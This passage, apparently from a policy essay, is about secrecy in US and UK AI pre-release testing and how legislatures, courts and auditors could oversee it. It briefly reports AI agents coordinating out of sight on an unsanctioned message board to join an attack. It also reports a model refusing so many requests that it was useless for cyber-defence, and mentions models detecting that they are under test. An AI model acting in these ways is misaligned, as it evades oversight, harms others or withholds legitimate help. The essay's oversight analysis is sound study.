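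Finally, people outside the process have no common standard. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports complaints from smaller AI labs, which may build a model for months without knowing whether it will need a review. Larger companies can become too cautious. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), the senators who asked for a public framework warned that American labs might be overcorrecting because they cannot see what the government wants. They mentioned a frontier model that refused so many requests that it was of little use for investigating cyberattacks. If such caution is common, unclear rules are making it harder to defend against those attacks.

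Secrecy about the federal review also makes independent evaluators' work harder. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, and found that some 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts these publications with the government's silence. Evaluators now designing tests for such behaviour cannot know whether the federal review already covers it, or whether their fixes conflict with federal requirements.

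### Thompson and Pozen on justified secrets

Some of these drawbacks are worth accepting, so the next question is who decides. The political theorist Dennis Thompson describes a dilemma in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Citizens cannot hold officials to account without knowing what they do, but some policies that citizens would support can work only in secret. Thompson's solution, which he calls second-order publicity, is to require openness about the decision to keep the secret. Officials may conceal a policy or process if they justify doing so in public, where others can challenge them.

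Second-order publicity for a hacking test would mean announcing that the tasks are secret, who decided this, why, and where people can object, without releasing any of the tasks. The June order comes fairly close to this for the benchmark. The president signed a public text that classifies it, and the reason is obvious enough that most critics do not ask to see the benchmark. The framework had no such justification. An anonymous White House official said only that unclassified material need not be broadcast to everyone, which asserts discretion without giving a reason that critics could dispute.

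*Deep Secrecy* (2010), by the legal scholar David Pozen, distinguishes deep secrets from shallow ones. A secret is deep when a small group of officials conceals its existence, so that outsiders cannot ask about it, check it or influence it. It is shallow when people know that officials are withholding something and can roughly guess what. Most secrets fall between the two. Their depth depends on how many and what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they find out.

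The White House framework is a fairly shallow secret. People know that it exists, and senators can write letters about it. By Pozen's measure, though, it is deeper than the number of readers would suggest, because its contents are known mainly to officials of one administration and the companies they review. The policy of making Britain wait was a much deeper secret until Politico reported it, since Parliament had no reason to suspect the American rule existed and so could not have questioned ministers about it.

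A small disclosure can make a deep secret shallow, meaning that outsiders learn something is being withheld without learning what it is. METR's right to report that Anthropic has redacted something important does this, and a public count of the internal-risk summaries that California receives would too. Such disclosures take little effort and reveal nothing hazardous, so there is rarely a good reason to omit them.

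However, officials can be open about keeping a secret and still withhold too much. Thompson's condition limits them only if another body can hear the challenge and overrule them. In the United States, a court can do that under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and allows agencies to withhold them only under listed exemptions.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

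On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the framework's text and legal basis, the names of the participating companies and their terms of participation. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or thresholds. It expected some documents to mix sensitive and harmless material, and asked the agencies to describe how much of each document they could not release (Protect Democracy, 2026).

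Protect Democracy wanted all four agencies to handle its requests quickly. On 17 August the cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal and appealed the next day. The science office would not accept a request sent as an attachment and wanted the text pasted into an email, according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026). The Treasury and the export-control bureau had not acknowledged the requests by the end of the month.

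Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the judge to order them to finish their searches by 15 September and, by the end of the month, to release what they could and list what they were withholding.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the framework appears to be unclassified, because the order classifies only the benchmarking and officials had shown the framework to private companies. It also gives three reasons for urgency. The legal protections that companies rely on when they share information with GOLD EAGLE were due to expire on 30 September, and Congress had to decide whether to renew them. California's legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. New models also kept passing through the review, so winning the case a year later would reveal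 how the government had treated products that were by then obsolete.

Outside the court, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump on 9 September asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which published the letter, led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories, who included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Public Citizen, accepted that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that showing the framework only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed to read it before writing its own rules. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, adds that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies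 out of its discussions.

Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. The White House did not respond to the network's repeated requests for comment. TechRadar reported the White House's general position that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to remain secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. Neither the coalition nor Protect Democracy disputes that, and they are asking for the other parts to be released.

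The science office released the first documents in mid-September, 132 pages with nearly all of them redacted, as Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. They showed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

In a joint status report the two sides filed on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms of participation the government had given companies for GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records of legal authority. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month. An agreement to process a request doesn't guarantee full release, but Protect Democracy had reason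 to expect more than it got.

On 30 October the cyber director's office answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the accompanying Vaughn index, in which an agency must describe each record it withholds and give the legal grounds for withholding it.

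| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (another statute forbids release), 5 (privileged communications) |
| Draft executive order of 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential commercial information) |

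The index lists nothing described as terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE. The agencies may never have given companies written terms, which would be surprising for a scheme that handles unfixed security flaws. Otherwise, they either did not find the terms or did not count them as terms of participation.

### How strong the exemptions look

The government's strongest case for secrecy probably concerns the trusted-partner messages. It argues that the names in them come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. Companies treat such lists as secret and might hesitate to submit them again if the names were released. But the 46 pages of messages could also contain dates, conditions or model names that don't identify any customer.

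The government could also withhold the draft order on ordinary grounds. Exemption 5 protects lawyers' advice and officials' discussions before a decision, and a draft with comments from the Office of Legal Counsel appears to contain both. But the government has cited no other record of its legal authority. If no other record exists and the government can withhold the draft, the public cannot learn what law it relies on for the programme.

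The case for withholding the framework itself looks weaker. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, and the letter asserts that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". But officials had shown the framework to companies in August, and a White House official had answered questions about it by discussing unclassified material. Officials may have classified it since, or it may quote a classified threshold, which they could black out. The office maintained that it could not reasonably separate any part of the seven pages for release, apparently including any description of a 30-day review period that the president had already announced.

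The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. That protection fits a company's report of a security flaw much better than it fits a policy the government wrote.

Exemption 5 is not a clear obstacle for Protect Democracy. Its protection for officials' deliberations generally ends when they adopt a policy, and the framework is finished and in use. The privilege for presidential communications can also cover final documents, but courts have limited it. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal judge in Washington refused to apply it to an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely inside the government, and criticised governing by "secret law". Sharing the framework with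 private companies may further weaken the government's claim. The government could reply that the companies received it in confidence and that hacking is more sensitive than foreign aid, and judges usually defer to officials on national security.

Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, but the lawsuit has produced some of the publicity that Thompson asks for. Before the suit, the only explanation on record was an anonymous remark to a reporter. Now the government has committed itself to specific legal grounds for each record, and a judge can reject them. The index also made part of the secret shallower by revealing that officials had sent messages about trusted partners since June. But Protect Democracy had to sue to get this far, and the letter came a month after the September dates that had made its request urgent.

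### Publishing the rules and protecting the tests

A public version of the framework could be short. It could define a covered model in words, describe the steps of a review and set time limits for each. It could also state which versions of a model the government tests, what the government may do with them, how it chooses trusted partners, and how a developer can contest a decision. The tasks, the answer keys and any threshold that reveals what the NSA knows could stay in a classified annex. The June order already separates the benchmark from the framework in this way.

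Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares AI regulation to banking regulation, where outside auditors need to understand how regulators define a violation, and customers need to know that the banks holding their savings must meet strong standards.

Officials can publish a revised version of the rules at any time, so publication need not stop them from keeping up with the technology. The revisions are often the most useful thing for outsiders to see. When Anthropic narrowed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons in August 2026, critics could compare the old wording with the new and object that the company was becoming less cautious. If the White House relaxed its own threshold the week before a favoured company's launch, nobody outside the process could tell.

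## Whether legislators can oversee what they cannot discuss in public

A government that will not publish something can still show it to a few legislators. Intelligence oversight has worked this way for decades, with committee members reading secret material they may not disclose. The US Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, the House did so in 1977, and Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) dates from 1994. The record of these committees is the best evidence on whether a committee could oversee confidential AI testing. The comparison is loose, because most intelligence work stays secret for a very long time, whereas many of the models that AISI and CAISI test are on sale within weeks.

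### Inspections and alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compare two ways of overseeing an agency. In a "police patrol" system, legislators inspect a sample of the agency's work on their own initiative, by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In a "fire alarm" system, legislators give citizens and interest groups the means to examine and challenge the agency's decisions, then step in when somebody complains.

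McCubbins and Schwartz argue that Congress sensibly prefers responding to complaints ("fire alarms") to inspecting agencies itself ("police patrols"). Patrols cover only a fraction of what an agency does, and legislators spend much of their time on conduct that nobody minds. With alarms, the people who complain do most of the monitoring, and a legislator who helps them gets the credit. Much of what looks like neglect of oversight may therefore be a reasonable choice.

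Legislators cannot rely on complaints to alert them to problems in secret work, because people cannot complain about something they don't know has happened. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and others who sued could not show that the government was going to intercept their communications. Legislators who oversee secret work therefore have to rely mainly on their own inspections, the kind of oversight that rewards them least.

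Even when testing is confidential, customers and outside researchers can discover that a released model's safeguards fail, as Amazon's researchers reportedly did with Fable 5. They cannot examine a model that its developer uses only internally, or tell whether a developer ignored a warning from AISI. Employees and embedded assessors might know, but confidentiality terms limit what they can say. Routine inspection would therefore add the most oversight for internal models and ignored warnings.

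### What Britain's closed committee can see and publish

The ISC has nine members from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, the two houses appoint them, and they elect their own chair. Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the committee oversees the spending, administration, policy and operations of MI5, MI6 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. It also oversees other security work listed in a memorandum of understanding with the prime minister.

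Ordinary select committees depend heavily on ministers' goodwill to get government papers, but the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) can legally require information. In October 2025, about a month after prosecutors dropped a case against two men accused of spying for China, the ISC announced that it had received the intelligence behind the case and would investigate how officials had used it (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025).

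The act still lets a secretary of state withhold sensitive information from the ISC in the interests of national security. It also lets a minister withhold anything that could properly be refused to an ordinary select committee, and those grounds are not limited to national security. This second power matters for AI because a minister who tells MPs that a list of tested models is commercially sensitive could give the ISC the same answer. The committee also has no right to information about current operations, although the Intelligence and Security Committee says it has examined them many times with ministers' agreement.

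Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) stopped taking evidence for its inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because the prime minister, Theresa May, would not let it question the officers it wanted to hear from. It published what it had in *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition: 2001–2010* (2018), which identified 232 cases in which British personnel kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected that a detainee was being mistreated. Two earlier ISC reports on the subject had found much less.

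Publication is slow partly because the government checks every report. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), the agencies first correct facts and request redactions, and they must show the committee what harm publishing each passage would do. If the committee rejects a request and the agency still expects serious damage, the head of the agency must argue the case to the committee in person. The prime minister then reviews the text. The committee can publish only once the prime minister has confirmed that nothing in it would harm the agencies' work, or once the committee has removed any harmful material. Asterisks mark the redactions in the published report.

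The law sets no deadline for the prime minister to clear a report. In 2017 the ISC began investigating Russian interference in British politics. Its report was due in March 2019, but the Institute for Government writes that the government seemingly delayed it because of its conclusions, not to protect secrets. The committee sent the final text to Boris Johnson in October 2019, and he cleared it the day after the December election. By then the committee no longer existed. Parliament later appointed a new one, which published the report immediately, in July 2020.

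Other reports have also taken years. The committee finished writing one on Iran in November 2023, but an election interrupted the work and the checks were still not complete 16 months later, in March 2025. At the rate AISI estimated in spring 2026, frontier cyber capabilities would double four times in 16 months. A committee that publishes this slowly can judge whether a testing system works but cannot tell Parliament anything useful about a particular release.

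The ISC has had real influence over longer periods. Its 2015 report on privacy recommended a new law setting out the agencies' intrusive powers, and Parliament passed one the following year. Members had seen how the agencies used those powers, and they could recommend limits without revealing any operation.

### Staff employed by a department they oversee

The small staff of the Intelligence and Security Committee are civil servants whom the Cabinet Office has employed since 1994. In 2013 the committee began overseeing two Cabinet Office units, and both sides agreed that its staff could not remain in the Cabinet Office, but they did. The Cabinet Office promised safeguards against interference, which the committee says the Cabinet Office has "completely ignored in recent years".

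The Cabinet Office also controls the committee's budget. Ministers and the committee agreed in 2013 on the equivalent of 15.1 full-time staff and £1.84 million a year. By 2024–25 the department had cut this to nine staff and £1.425 million. Over the same period the Joint Intelligence Organisation, one of the two Cabinet Office units, grew from just over 50 staff to 116, and the combined annual spending of the organisations the committee oversees rose by about £3 billion. The committee reported that at times it could not carry out its statutory functions.

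In May 2025 Lord Beamish, who chairs the Intelligence and Security Committee, publicly accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards on the committee's independence (The Record, *British intelligence facing 'oversight crisis' from government interference*). Two months later the committee met the prime minister for the first time in more than ten years, and he agreed to provide more resources. In April 2026 Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, confirmed to an MP that the department had accepted the budget increase, but officials were still working with the committee on "the best operating model for the future" (Jarvis (2026), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*).

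The government accepted the committee's main complaints, and the figures are hard to dismiss, although the committee has an interest in getting more money and staff. A closed committee is unusually vulnerable to this kind of pressure because the public cannot see which inquiries it has dropped.

### Whether the ISC can examine AISI

AISI does not appear to be within the remit of the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), which lists eight organisations that it oversees: the three agencies, Defence Intelligence, the National Cyber Force, the Home Office's Homeland Security Group, and the Cabinet Office's Joint Intelligence Organisation and National Security Secretariat. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office did not add it to the list, because the ISC oversees only those two units of the department.

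The committee reads its remit more broadly. It maintains that the list is not exhaustive and that it should oversee all of the government's intelligence and security activities. Ministers told Parliament in 2012 and 2013 that the ISC would cover substantively all such work in central government, and that the memorandum could change as departments reorganised. But they had not updated it 12 years after its publication. Jarvis said in April 2026 that the Cabinet Office was reviewing it.

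Adding AISI to the committee's remit would not need a new law. The prime minister and the committee would have to agree, and the work would have to concern "intelligence or security matters". Much of AISI's work clearly does. Kyle said its new name reflected its focus on security, and Narayan told an MP in March 2026 that it works with the national security community. Its research on whether people can keep control of advanced AI might be a less clear case, depending on how broadly the prime minister and the committee interpret "security".

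The earlier case of the Investment Security Unit suggests what happens without ISC oversight. The government created the unit to advise on the security risks of foreign takeovers and later moved it into the National Security Secretariat, which the ISC oversees. But scrutiny of the unit stayed with the Business and Trade Committee, which has also pressed AISI hardest. The ISC says nobody has adequately explained how a committee that cannot routinely handle classified papers is supposed to scrutinise the unit.

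But if the ISC began overseeing AISI while its own staff still worked for the Cabinet Office, it would be using Cabinet Office employees to scrutinise another Cabinet Office body.

### Telling eight people in Congress

The National Security Act requires the president to keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests, the president may limit notice of a covert action to eight members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior opposition member of each intelligence committee. Covert actions are operations meant to influence events abroad without revealing the American role. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces this "Gang of Eight" rule to a 1980 law.

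On 17 July 2003 officials briefed Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, about an NSA programme that intercepted Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. That day he sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. Media Matters (2006) quotes him as saying that because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities".

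The letter stayed secret until December 2005, after the New York Times had revealed the programme. President Bush and his advisers then suggested that briefings in Congress had fully vetted it, according to CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*. The administration could thus use a briefing as evidence of consultation even though it had given Rockefeller no practical way to assess the programme.

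The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, rejected this account. The Washington Times (2005) reported that he was "puzzled" by the letter. Roberts argued that senators have considerable power over the executive and that Rockefeller should not have feigned helplessness. Rockefeller could indeed have pressed for more briefings or opposed money for the NSA, but he would have needed the votes of colleagues to whom he could not explain his reasons.

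The administration may also have applied the wrong rule. According to Secrecy News, Dennis Blair, later President Obama's intelligence director, told the Senate that neither the surveillance programme nor the CIA's detention programme was a covert action, so officials should not have limited briefings on either to the eight. Since Congress tightened the procedure in 2010, the president must give written reasons for restricting a briefing and review the restriction within 180 days. The other members of the two committees must receive a general description of what the eight were told.

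Testing an AI model before release is not a covert action either, so officials could not rely on the eight-person rule to keep test results from the full committees. They could still informally brief a few leaders. Those leaders would face a worse version of Rockefeller's difficulty, because even a good lawyer would struggle to tell whether a model had failed a hacking test because it lacked skill or because the testers had set it up badly.

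### The Senate inquiry into CIA detention

The Senate intelligence committee's inquiry into the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects shows how much more legislators can learn when they have staff and documents. The CIA briefed only the committee's leaders on the programme until September 2006, when the other members heard about it hours before President Bush announced it publicly. The committee started looking more closely only after the New York Times reported in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations.

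In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation. Its staff worked in a secure building that the CIA provided and went through more than six million pages of cables, emails and other records. Their report, which ran to over 6,700 pages, concluded that the interrogation techniques had not been an effective way to obtain intelligence, and that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information to Congress and the White House. The staff established this by comparing what the CIA had said in briefings with the agency's own records, so no series of ministerial or agency briefings could have done the same.

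The CIA still controlled the building and the computers. In 2010 its personnel removed about 900 documents or pages they had already given the committee. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the part of the network reserved for Senate staff, and the agency's director apologised.

Most of the committee's Republicans withdrew from the inquiry in 2009, after a criminal investigation made it unlikely that CIA officers would agree to interviews. The Republicans and the CIA later disputed several of the inquiry's conclusions and criticised the committee for not interviewing the people involved. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, nearly six years after voting to begin the inquiry, and the full report is still classified.

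An inquiry into AI tests could be much smaller. Within months, a few investigators could read the main files on the 30-odd models that AISI had reported testing by April 2026. But they would need the institute's records, not just its reports, and a computer system that neither the institute nor a developer could alter.

### Expertise and elections

The political scientist Amy Zegart explains in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) why such efforts are rare. She focuses on two weaknesses, limited expertise and limited control over budgets, and argues that Congress has chosen to keep both.

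As part of her evidence on expertise, she compares how long members serve on different committees. The intelligence committees have had far fewer long-serving members than the armed services committees, largely because both chambers originally limited service to eight years. The Senate dropped its limit in 2004, but the House kept one. A new member needs years to learn how the agencies work and, unlike a new member of the agriculture committee, cannot prepare by reading newspapers or talking to lobbyists. Separate appropriations committees decide how much money the agencies actually get, so officials can often disappoint the committees that know them best without losing funding. Members of the appropriations committees have little reason to give up that power.

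Zegart's data on interest groups help explain why voters do not force a change. Far fewer groups work on intelligence than on domestic policy, so legislators who master it gain few allies or donations. They can also tell voters little about what they have achieved. Zegart and Julie Quinn called this an "electoral disconnection" in a 2010 article.

AI as a whole attracts much more attention from voters and organised groups than intelligence does. The 28 organisations that asked for the White House framework would probably notice if a committee did nothing about it. But the companies being tested are also well organised and lobby hard, so the danger that they capture the committee is larger than in most intelligence work. Members also get little credit for careful work in closed sessions, as with intelligence. British MPs asked little about AISI in July 2026, even though they were speaking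 in public and could have used the answers.

### Choosing a committee

Britain's quickest option is to add AISI to the ISC's memorandum. The committee already has secure storage, vetted staff and a legal power to require information from the government. But its powers do not cover private companies, so it would see what a developer had given AISI but could not demand anything the developer had withheld.

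In the United States, different congressional committees oversee different parts of the testing. Under the June order, the NSA sets the threshold for covered models, so the intelligence committees should have a right to be informed about at least some of that work. The commerce and science committees deal with CAISI. Officials might argue that designing a benchmark is not an intelligence activity and so need not be reported to the intelligence committees. A testing law could settle this by naming the committees that must receive the results, or by creating a joint subcommittee with members from each.

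The usual objection to giving legislators secrets is that they will leak them, and they sometimes do. Patrick Leahy left the Senate intelligence committee in 1987 after letting a reporter read a confidential draft report. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. British law is stricter with legislators, since members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee are subject to a section of the Official Secrets Act under which prosecutors need not prove that a disclosure did any damage.

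The committee can reduce the risk by not asking for the jailbreaks themselves or the model's weights. To judge AISI's work, it needs to know the test results, what the testers told the developer, and whether anyone checked the fix.

### Closed sessions and what members may say afterwards

Much of the secrecy around AI testing is commercial, and a committee does not need security clearances to hear commercial secrets. Select committees can already take evidence in private. The business committee could hold a closed session with AISI on a model about to be released, leaving only classified findings to the ISC, which was set up to oversee the intelligence agencies rather than AI companies.

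A closed session can also keep a member quiet. An MP who hears in private that AISI lacked time to test a model may feel unable to repeat it, even after the Financial Times has reported it. Committees should settle in advance what members may say. At a minimum, members should be able to say publicly that they have seen the evidence and whether it supports what the minister told Parliament. Minutes would prevent later arguments about who objected, like the one between Rockefeller and Roberts.

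The House of Commons tried another arrangement in 2026. On 4 February it demanded government documents about Lord Mandelson, with the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) to consider redactions. On 5 March the ISC (2026) examined the one document with a proposed redaction and directed that the redaction be made. The government published the first documents on 11 March and many more on 1 June. In November Cat Little (2026) of the Cabinet Office told the committee that officials were preparing a further set, which they had held back at the police's request. She said officials would check these documents for passages that could harm national security or international relations.

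MPs could use the same procedure for a list of the models AISI has tested. It would let a parliamentary committee decide what the public may read, rather than the minister who might be embarrassed. But the procedure starts with a vote of the whole House, which the government can usually win, and someone else would have to judge claims of commercial confidentiality.

### Technical staff and auditors

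Giving security clearance to committee members but not to any experts would repeat the mistake of Rockefeller's briefing. The Intelligence and Security Committee says that technological change means it now needs specialists for some subjects, but that its staffing in 2025 left no room for them. Three or four people who have run model evaluations could greatly improve a committee's questions. They would know to ask whether AISI tested the version that went on sale, and how often the model detected that it was being tested.

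Legislatures would find it difficult to hire staff with the right experience. AI companies pay far more, and most qualified people have worked for a developer or may want to. A legislature could pay above its normal scales, bar staff from holding shares in AI companies, and make them wait before joining one. If these rules are too strict, few people will apply, so it might be better to recruit some academics and evaluators on short secondments and disclose their interests.

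An audit office could take on the regular inspection that members have little incentive to do. Britain's National Audit Office already has regular access to protectively marked information for its own work. It could sample AISI's files each year and check how long the testers had each model, which tier of tests they ran, and whether anyone verified developers' fixes. It could not recommend making the tests compulsory, but its figures would help MPs decide whether to do so. Auditors would need technical advice too, or they might confirm that AISI followed its procedures without noticing that the procedures were poor.

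### A reviewer who reports to the legislature

A law could instead create a permanent reviewer with a right to see everything. Britain already has one for surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge whose office inspects how the intelligence agencies, police and other bodies use their powers. In *Security Minister speech at the IPCO Conference*, Jarvis (2026) called this independent oversight integral to the legislation. The commissioner reports at least once a year to the prime minister, who must lay the report before Parliament but can leave out passages that would harm national security.

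Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has a similar role. meadowlakeNOW's *Spy watchdog reviewing Canadian security agencies’ use of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes its study of how security bodies define, use and oversee AI. The study covers the government's own use of AI, not the testing of companies' models, but it shows that a general security reviewer can take on the subject. The agency has a statutory right to the information security bodies hold, except cabinet confidences. Canadian law also sets a deadline for the prime minister to put the agency's annual report before Parliament, and a similar deadline would have helped the ISC in 2019.

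Unlike members of a committee, a reviewer can work on AI testing full time and does not have to seek election on work that cannot be discussed in public. A reviewer can still become too close to the people under review, especially in a field this small. A single fixed term would remove the temptation to please ministers to be reappointed, and Parliament could approve the choice of reviewer. The reviewer should not be able to approve or block a release, because someone who had approved one would be reluctant to find fault with it later.

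The law would also have to let the reviewer correct the public record. In the week Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a reviewer with access to AISI's files could have told the business committee that Narayan's assurance of a first look no longer held, without naming the model or revealing anything about the talks with Washington.

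## What bank supervision and the handling of software flaws show

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner already reviews GCHQ's secret decisions about security flaws in products that the public uses. When GCHQ finds a flaw, it can tell the maker, who can fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. American agencies face the same choice and make it through a committee. Bank supervisors also work from confidential evidence, and have done so for much longer. Both fields have combined internal, executive and statutory checks, and their records show what each check added.

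### How American agencies decide whether to keep a flaw

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no patch exists. The US government finds some itself and gets others from contractors and allies. It decides what to do with them through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which "equities" means the agencies' competing interests. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps:

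1. The agency that found the flaw sends a description to the secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. They have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies disagree, the one that found the flaw can bring in experts to argue its case, and the review board votes. The members include the NSA, the CIA, Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State.
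4. If the board votes to disclose, the agency has seven business days to do so. If it votes to keep the flaw, it reconsiders every year. When the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw, the members have one business day to decide again.

The board can also compromise, for example by warning only selected organisations or by limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

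Agencies do not have to submit a software flaw to the board if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. They must report these exclusions to the board's chair and tell the other members how many there were.

The process for handling software flaws gives agencies that defend networks a vote alongside agencies that attack them, which is a real internal check. But every voting agency is part of the executive, and nobody represents the people whose computers stay vulnerable.

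### From a secret charter to a one-page report

The government wrote the first charter for its review of software flaws in 2010 and classified the fact that the process existed. For the next three years, agencies did not follow it. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and did so internally. Because the process was what Pozen calls a deep secret, one whose existence is itself hidden, nobody outside could complain that agencies were ignoring the charter.

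In 2014, researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, and Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this. To support its denial, it revealed a formal process that had until then been secret, and described it as "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". This assurance may have been accurate about policy in 2014, but ODNI did not mention the three years in which agencies had failed to use the process, which a committee would most have wanted to ask about.

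Later disclosures came from a lawsuit, the White House and Congress. The table draws on Zero Day, FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), and the U.S. Code's *Report on national security systems* and the sections that follow it.

| Date | Change | What outsiders learned | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The government released the 2010 charter in response to a lawsuit | The steps, the members and the exemptions | All figures |
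| November 2017 | The White House published a revised charter | Which agencies decide and what they must weigh | All figures, and how the board measures risk |
| December 2019 | Congress required yearly reports to its intelligence committees | The committees became entitled to the numbers submitted, disclosed and excluded | The public was entitled to nothing |
| March 2022 | Congress required publication of an unclassified appendix | The public became entitled to the numbers disclosed and known to be patched | The numbers reviewed and excluded |

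Some members of Congress had wanted more. On 17 May 2017, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Blake Farenthold, a Texas Republican, introduced the *PATCH Act of 2017* (U.S. Congress, 2017) in the House. Days earlier, the WannaCry ransomware had spread around the world by exploiting a Windows flaw that the NSA had used and then lost control of.

The bill would have established the review board in law, with the secretary of homeland security as chair. Agencies would have had to submit every flaw that was not publicly known, unless they already planned to share it, so buying a flaw under a non-disclosure agreement would no longer have kept it from the board. The board would have reported each year how many flaws it reviewed, released and withheld, with an unclassified version for the public. Inspectors general would have reported separately on their own work. According to LegiScan's *US HB2481*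 (2017), the bill died in committee.

The White House published its revised charter six months after the bill was introduced. The new charter favoured disclosure more than the old one did, and agencies were to put the public's interest first unless they had a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. But it remained a policy that a president can rewrite. The only part Congress has since put into law is a duty to report, which requires an intelligence agency to tell the intelligence committees within 30 days of significantly changing how it decides which flaws to submit.

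### Thirty-nine flaws, and an unknown number of patches

The first public figures appeared in January 2025, five years after Congress created the reporting duty. ODNI's single-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* shows that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 had been submitted for the first time, and the other ten came from reconsiderations that began in earlier years.

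Officials had long claimed that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review, but readers cannot check this from the appendix. The board would have kept about three flaws if the 29 it disclosed were 90% of those it considered for the first time, and 29 if they were half. Neither figure would include flaws that agencies had excluded from review. The intelligence committees should be able to make a better estimate, since their classified version must include the number submitted. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who sits on the Senate committee, told Zero Day that even this does not allow proper oversight. The aide wanted the public to know how often the agencies that attack networks outvote those that defend them.

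Congress had also asked how many of the disclosed flaws were known to have been patched. ODNI answered that the number was unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. Congress had required a report on a fact without requiring anyone to record it, which is probably the most useful lesson for anyone drafting a law on AI testing. A law requiring AISI or CAISI to report how many of its warnings led to a fix could produce the same answer unless it also required that body to check with the developers.

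Wyden published the appendix after receiving it from ODNI. Zero Day reported that ODNI was supposed to have produced appendices going back to 2018 but had made only this one available. A legal duty gave Wyden something to ask for, but it did not make the agencies comply on time.

### GCHQ invites a judge to look

Britain went further in letting an outsider examine the decisions. GCHQ acknowledged its own equities process in November 2018 and invited the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) to oversee it. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* describes three levels in the process. The first is a technical panel of experts from across the intelligence agencies. The second is an Equity Board, which brings in other departments when necessary and usually has a chair from the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that defends British networks. The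 third is an oversight committee, headed by the centre's chief executive, which can decide cases the board refers to it. GCHQ starts from the position that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest.

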